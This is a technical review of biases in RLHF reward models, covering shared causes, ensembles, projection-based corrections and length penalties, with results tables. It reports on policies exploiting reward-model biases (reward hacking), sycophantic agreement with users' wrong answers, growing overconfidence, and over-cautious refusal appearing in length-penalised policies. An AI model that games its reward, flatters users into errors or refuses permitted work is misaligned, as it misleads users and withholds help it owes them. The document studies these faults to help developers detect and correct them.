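Two reward models from different developers may have the same bias because they learned from the same preference data, started from the same language model, or went through the same kind of filtering. Knowing the cause helps predict which other models will have the bias. For example, a bias that comes from a popular dataset should appear in any reward model trained on that dataset, whatever language model it started from.

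#### Common preference data

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* looks for its five biases in the training data of the four reward models it tested, which all came from one Skywork collection. That collection combines several public datasets and is used to train many of the best open reward models. The researchers labelled each answer in 2,500 of its comparisons for each feature, using a token count for length and a yes-or-no flag for lists.

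When only one of the two answers had a list, the labeller chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The study then measures how strongly each feature predicts preferences by correlating the difference in the feature between the two answers in a pair with the choice. On the matched pairs, the average correlation over the five features was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for human ones. The difference in sign is more important than the difference in size, since people on average slightly disliked what the model liked. The paper compares only the sizes when it describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences.

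The paper suggests that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their data. The figures for lists support this, because a 65.5% preference in the data became 89.5% in the models. The figures for jargon don't. The models chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time, slightly less than the 54.4% in the data but far more than the 20.9% among people shown matched pairs. For jargon, it is more likely that the data didn't train the models to penalise it, perhaps because technical words in natural answers often come with real expertise.

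All four models learned from the same data but started from different language models (two Gemma and two Llama models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters), so comparing them could have shown how much the starting model matters. The study's main results are averages over the four, which makes them good evidence that this dataset produces these biases but little evidence of how stable the biases are across starting models.

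The three LLM judges in the study, which didn't learn from this collection in the same way, chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often as people did. The positive sign for agreement in the table of five models therefore holds for answers that a user suggests to a factual question, but it may not extend to flattery or to agreement with opinions.

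#### Common starting models

A reward model could inherit a bias toward certain text from the language model it started from. Most open reward models start from a few model families, so an inherited bias would be widespread. Fein and colleagues cite *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) as some evidence for such a link. *RewardBench 2* found that RLHF works better when the policy and the reward model start from the same language model.

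Their own style measurements allow a more direct check. These are the correlations between each reward model's scores and the styles of four language models:

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.13 | +0.14 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.37 | +0.10 | +0.15 | −0.08 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.09 |
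| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.08 | −0.18 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.27 | +0.11 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

There is no sign here that reward models especially favour the style of the model they were built on. In the Llama 3.1 column, the two reward models built on Llama 3.1 have correlations of 0.19 and 0.11, close to the 0.17 and 0.10 of the two built on Qwen. In the Qwen3 8B column, the reward model built on Qwen3 8B ties for the lowest value.

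All five reward models favour the style of Qwen2.5 7B. DeBERTa can't have learned this from Qwen2.5 text in its training data, because the reward model dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Text that resembles Qwen2.5's may be better, or it may share features that most raters and reward models like. Correlations with the styles of Llama 2 are negative for all three Skywork models and positive for the other two. This split by developer again suggests that training matters more than the starting model.

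There is, however, some evidence that reward models behave differently depending on their base model. When the scorers had to choose a confidence label, the two built on Llama chose labels that matched their accuracy better than the two built on Qwen did. The Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork's V2 also differed in their sensitivity to noisy prompts. The base model probably determines what a reward model can recognise, but has less influence than the preference data on what it rewards.

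#### Common filtering

If the newer models penalize length because Skywork and AllenAI both curated against long answers, the shared direction of the bias reflects a current practice among developers. It could change again in the next generation, once developers start compensating for the length penalty.

Public datasets can spread corrections as well as biases. The Skywork collection includes the OffsetBias data, so a developer who uses the collection also adopts the OffsetBias corrections, perhaps without testing for side effects.

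#### Why averaging several models may not help

Developers sometimes combine reward models into an ensemble and use the average score. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models but leaves those they share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024, cited by Fein and colleagues) reports in its subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

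Averaging the effects in the table of five models indicates which biases an ensemble would be likely to keep. The average length effect is −4.8 points, much smaller than most of the individual values, because DeBERTa's large positive value cancels much of the effect in the others. Without DeBERTa, which no one would now include, the average is −14.6. The average hedging effect across all five is −22.6 points, since nothing cancels it. These averages are only rough indications, because changes in accuracy don't combine as simply as scores do, but an ensemble of current models would probably keep both biases.

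### Larger models and closed ones

The models on the panel of five have at most about 8 billion parameters each. Zang and colleagues included some larger ones. On chat, their five models with 27 billion parameters or more failed an average of one test in ten, while the other 21 failed an average of 4.9 in ten.

Size may not be the reason, since two of the five are general-purpose models acting as judges and two of the others come from one developer. The measure can also miss damage at both ends of its scale. A scorer that starts close to 50% confident has little confidence to lose, and one that scores the better answer 20 points higher can still be almost 100% confident after its lead falls to 10. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that weaknesses found in 8-billion-parameter models carry over to larger ones.

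Outsiders can rarely test the reward models that matter most, which are those that large developers use to train their own chatbots. Sharma and colleagues could examine the preference model behind Claude 2 because the work took place at Anthropic. Fein and colleagues think it plausible that reward models also respond to the writing styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, whose answers are common in preference data, but they couldn't check this because they lacked access to those models' token probabilities. Commercial LLM judges are easier to test, but they differ from reward models in sycophancy, so testing one can't replace testing the other.

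### Which signs a tester can predict

For a new scalar reward model, the evidence supports a predicted sign in two categories, and only on questions with known answers:

| Category | Expected sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Lower score for the hedged answer | One-sided |
| Matching an answer the user suggested | Higher score | One-sided |
| Flattery and agreement with opinions | None | Two-sided |
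| Length | None; it reverses between models and between tests | Two-sided |
| Bold text | Probably higher | Two-sided |
| Other formatting | None; it depends on the format and the request | Two-sided |
| Order of options in the prompt | Probably favours the first in newer models | Two-sided |
| Style of a particular language model | None | Two-sided |
| Self-praise | Probably higher, from one clear result | Two-sided |

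The order of two answers and self-preference apply to judges. Both have appeared with either sign, so they need two-sided tests as well.

The preference for bold text is a borderline case of a stable bias. Six of the seven scorers that Zhang and colleagues tested strongly favoured bold text, and so did Skywork-V2-8B. But developers now know about this preference and may train against it, and in small tests in reward-lens, one model favoured Markdown while another disfavoured it.

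A one-sided test, which looks for a bias only in the predicted direction, needs only about a fifth fewer pairs than a two-sided test with the same significance level and the same chance of detecting a bias. But if the bias runs the other way, the one-sided test will miss it however many pairs the tester adds. So when a developer hasn't disclosed how it filtered its data, a two-sided test is the better choice, even for hedging and agreement.

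## What a detected bias does in training, and what removing it does

A failed test reveals a fault in the reward model, but the policy trained against that model, which is what matters to users, doesn't always pick up the fault. Skywork-V2-8B gave extra points for triple spaces between words, but a policy can gain from this only if it writes triple spaces, which language models hardly ever do. Wang and colleagues caution, as Lamparth and colleagues note, that an optimised policy need not learn the bias. But best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both search for high-scoring answers, so they will probably exploit a bias if the policy's ordinary answers sometimes contain the feature it rewards.

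### How often the policy shows the feature

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy has a known ideal result:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. If a feature adds $b$ points and nothing else about the answers differs, training multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $b = 0.41$ and $\beta = 0.1$ (an invented value), that factor is about 60. The effect on the policy then depends on how common the feature was to begin with:

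| Share of answers with the feature before training | Share after ideal training | Chance that at least one of 64 samples has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 87% | 99.9% |

The last column is an upper limit on how often best-of-64 selection can pick an answer with the feature.

Rare features affect real training even less, because the policy learns only from the answers it samples. A feature that occurs in one answer in a million will almost certainly not appear in a run of a few thousand. A mild preference for bold text, which chatbots use often, could therefore change a policy more than a strong preference for triple spaces. Before training, a tester can count how often each feature on the list appears in a few hundred of the policy's answers, and give priority to biases whose features are fairly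 common.

### A run that left known biases out of the policy

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model against the reward model Skywork-V2-8B. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt (here four) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained for 600 steps with each of four random seeds.

In the tests by Fein and colleagues, this reward model's accuracy fell 27.1 points when the correct answer contained a hedge, and it favored about 31% of users' wrong suggestions. The policy seems to have learned neither bias. Its average stated confidence on trivia questions was 0.81 before training and 0.80 after. When a user challenged a correct answer, the policy switched to a wrong one 65% of the time before training and 58% after. Answer length grew only from 192 to 204 tokens.

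This is fairly weak evidence that the biases are harmless. The training was light. It adjusted only a small set of added weights, and each run used about 2,400 answers if each step used a single group of four, as the listed batch size suggests. A cap of 256 tokens left little room for longer answers. Giving a numerical probability for a trivia answer also differs from hedging in prose.

Other policies have learned the biases of the reward models that scored them. In 2023 experiments by Singhal and colleagues, answers on one dataset more than doubled in length. Zang and colleagues also found that a reward model's audit result predicted how much altered training data would harm a policy.

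The best-known case in a released product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI has acknowledged a link between user feedback and the chatbot's behaviour, but linking a probe result to that behaviour would require a test of the reward model from before the release.

### Subtracting a bias direction

If a bias does look dangerous, a developer can retrain the reward model or correct its scores. Fein and colleagues correct the model's internal state. Just before the final layer produces a score, the reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. They collect these lists for answers with a feature ($\mathbf{h}^{+}$) and without it ($\mathbf{h}^{-}$), take the difference between the two averages, and scale it to length 1:

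$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-} \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ is the bias direction. The second formula subtracts the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that part to remove. With $\alpha = 1$, nothing remains along $\mathbf{p}$. To correct several biases at once, the researchers first adjust the directions to be at right angles to one another.

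When the final layer is a weighted sum with weights $\mathbf{w}$, as it usually is, the new score is

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \alpha\,(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h}).$$

Suppose (with invented numbers) that $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p}$ is −0.5 for a length direction, and that $\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ is 3 for a wordy answer and 1 for a concise one. The reward model then deducts 1.5 points from the wordy answer and 0.5 from the concise one. Full removal cancels both deductions, so the wordy answer gains 1 point relative to the concise one. If $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p}$ were +0.5, the same formula would cancel a bonus. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the sign of the bias in advance, which is useful for length, but full removal also discards any useful information along the same direction.

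These are the results before and after the correction:

| Reward model | Accuracy with a verbose correct maths answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer has a hedge (points) | Gap between first and last option in free text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 | 23.3 → 12.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 | 9.6 → 8.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 | 5.8 → 4.4 |
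| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 | 7.3 → 6.0 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 | 7.7 → 7.1 |

The length correction lowered DeBERTa's accuracy because that accuracy had come from a preference for long answers. It restored about 19 of the 25 points the AllenAI model had lost, which suggests that the model could still recognise most long correct solutions and had been penalising their length or style. The correction changed accuracy on concise answers by less than a point for the four newer models.

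The correction worked best on the bias against hedging. Before it, Skywork's Llama model scored the direct version of a correct MMLU answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% when it hadn't. Afterwards, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The model evidently contained some information about its own reliability, which the penalty for hedging had hidden. On maths, the two figures still differed little after the correction (59.9% and 50.8%).

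The correction for option order was much less effective. It roughly halved DeBERTa's average gap but reduced the other models' gaps by only 0.6 to 1.4 points.

Removing a bias fully isn't always best. When reward models chose between low, medium and high confidence labels, full removal raised the correlation between label and accuracy from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork's larger Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for its Llama model. Half-strength removal left the Llama model's correlation almost unchanged, at 0.353. Developers therefore have to tune the removal strength $\alpha$ for each model.

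#### Agreement and model style

The method works poorly on agreement with the user. In 17 of 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the corrected model agreed with wrong suggestions less often, but in 18 of the 20, correct suggestions fixed fewer of its errors. The worst case was the AllenAI model on maths, where the share of errors that a correct suggestion fixed fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

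This trade-off was likely because Fein and colleagues build the direction from answers that agree with the user and answers that don't, so it doesn't capture whether the user is right. They also trained classifiers on the reward models' internal states to tell agreement with a correct user from agreement with a wrong one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77. If the internal states barely distinguish the two cases, removing a single direction can't eliminate agreement with wrong users while preserving agreement with correct ones.

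The paper puts model style in the same "high-complexity" group, but the evidence for this is weaker. A classifier detected style with scores of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered them to between 0.53 and 0.62. For length, which counts as a simple bias, the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.77. For option order, one of the starting scores was only 0.64. By this test, style doesn't look clearly different from the biases the method is supposed to fix.

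### What the correction costs

A correction that removed useful information would lower accuracy on a general benchmark. On RewardBench 2, the five models' average accuracy was 70.1% without a correction and at least 69.3% with one. Among the newer models, AllenAI's lost the most, at 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues count a correction as harmless if it lowers accuracy by less than 5 points. That threshold is generous, since about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

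Best-of-N selection is a harder test. They went back to their sets of 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, let each reward model pick one answer per set, and compared the picks before and after a correction. They did the same with the length calibration from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. In the table, 50% means that a correction made the picks neither better nor worse, after an adjustment for length:

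| Reward model | Link between score and length: uncorrected | After projection | After calibration | Win rate after projection | Win rate after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
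| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |

The link with length is the average correlation within a prompt. Ignoring signs, projection reduced it from 0.10 to 0.04. Calibration raised it slightly, to 0.12, although the method had passed its own audit on pooled prompts. Lamparth and colleagues report in their conference abstract that a length correction reintroduced bias on three of four leading models, meaning the three newer models whose link with length grew stronger. The picks got significantly worse on two of the five models and significantly better on two others.

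The AllenAI model also shows a risk of projection, which almost eliminated the link between its scores and answer length but made the answers it picked worse. Removing a bias doesn't necessarily improve the answers, so a developer has to measure both.

The same experiment on maths questions measures quality more clearly, since the selected answer is either right or wrong. Projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the entire gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models averaged 69.4% both before and after. With the calibration, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

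These comparisons come from one research group. Fein and Lamparth led both papers, which report the same experiment, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm the first. The group also ran the rival method at a default setting without tuning it for each reward model.

### A length penalty that also changed accuracy

In their GRPO experiment, Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when a developer penalises length during training. They changed the reward to

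$$\tilde r = r - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

and trained four policies at each of three values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 8$, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
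| Free-form accuracy (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers by about a sixth. With the stronger penalty, the policy also answered fewer trivia questions correctly, claimed slightly more confidence, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were correct. Accuracy and confidence did not change in the unpenalised runs, so the penalty must be responsible. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which a correction for one bias shifts the policy towards another.

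The policy became more overconfident, mostly because its accuracy fell. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 with no penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest penalty. Lost accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for 0.04. The experiment doesn't explain why the policy forgot or garbled so many answers when its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. The researchers didn't count refusals, which would also lower accuracy, though they think it unlikely that refusals increased.

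The size of the drop is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling error from a thousand questions would give a margin of only about 0.03, so accuracy must have varied a great deal across the four runs.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedges and that the reward model's preference for confidence then dominated, but they didn't test this directly. A simpler mechanism could also contribute, since hedges add length. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so dropping it raises the penalized reward by about 0.7 points at $\lambda = 8$, even if the reward model scores the answer the same without it.

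A 2025 study by Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of length penalty to three other policies. Those policies still got worse late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusal. The study shows this fault only through examples and doesn't compare the policies with unpenalised ones, but it suggests that the side effect of a length penalty varies between set-ups.

### Why correcting one feature moves another

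A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model adds up three features with equal weight: length, confidence and quality. If these features follow a bell curve in the starting policy's answers, the formula for ideal training has an exact solution. When a correction removes the weight on length, the average level of any feature $j$ in the trained policy changes by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\Sigma_{\text{length},\,j}}{\beta},$$

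where $\Sigma_{\text{length},\,j}$ is the covariance between length and feature $j$ in the starting policy's answers. Take $\beta = 1$ and suppose that this policy's longer answers tend to be less confident (covariance −0.3) and better (+0.2). Removing the reward for length then raises confidence by 0.3 and lowers quality by 0.2. With another starting policy, whose long answers are no less confident but are worse (−0.2), the identical correction leaves confidence alone and raises quality by 0.2.

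The reward for confidence is the same before and after the length correction. Confidence changes only because it is correlated with length in the policy's answers, so "redirected pressure" is a loose description of this process.

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by two questions:

| | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers get better | Success | Success with a side effect |
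| Answers get worse | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

They prove in the simplified model that benchmark scores aren't always enough to tell these outcomes apart. All four can occur with the same reward model, correction and benchmark answers if only the starting policy differs. Including the true quality of every benchmark answer wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on covariances over the policy's answers.

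The proof does not show how often benchmarks mislead in practice. Benchmark accuracy was a useful but incomplete guide in a study by Wen and colleagues that the paper cites. Across ten reward models, benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning.

### Several biases on the policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues propose running the corrected reward model in best-of-N selection or a short training run, and comparing the resulting answers with those from the uncorrected model. The comparison should cover quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and should use two or more starting policies from different model families, since the outcome can depend on the policy.

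Of the 30 works reviewed on removing biases, 13 never measured the effect on a policy's quality. Twelve found an improvement but didn't report whether other biases had changed. The other five showed quality falling in at least one setting.

Sycophancy belongs on the list because it can be linked to length. Eight chatbots gave 14,375 answers to forum posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the author were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controls for the chatbot and the post, so a penalty for length might favour endorsement. But the direction of this link isn't reliable. Another study the paper cites found that training a policy to exploit either wordiness or sycophancy increased both. In the paper's own GRPO runs, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave in to a user.

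They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a correction. In the projection results for one Skywork model, the hedging correction shrank the average gap between better and worse answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. In the formula for ideal training, dividing every score by four has the same effect as making the drift penalty four times as strong. A policy trained on the corrected scores could therefore look less biased only because it had learned less from them.

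If quality falls after a correction, the developer can repeat the test with a weaker correction. An improvement at half strength would mean the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried useful information.

A developer can also check with less compute, and without any training, by sampling answers from the starting policy, weighting each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ under the old and the new scores, and comparing the weighted averages of each feature. This works only if the starting policy already produces the kinds of answers that training would favour, so it will miss a habit that first appears late in a long run. Even a full training run shows changes only in the features that someone measures, so a policy that passes on length, confidence and sycophancy could still have started to refuse too often.
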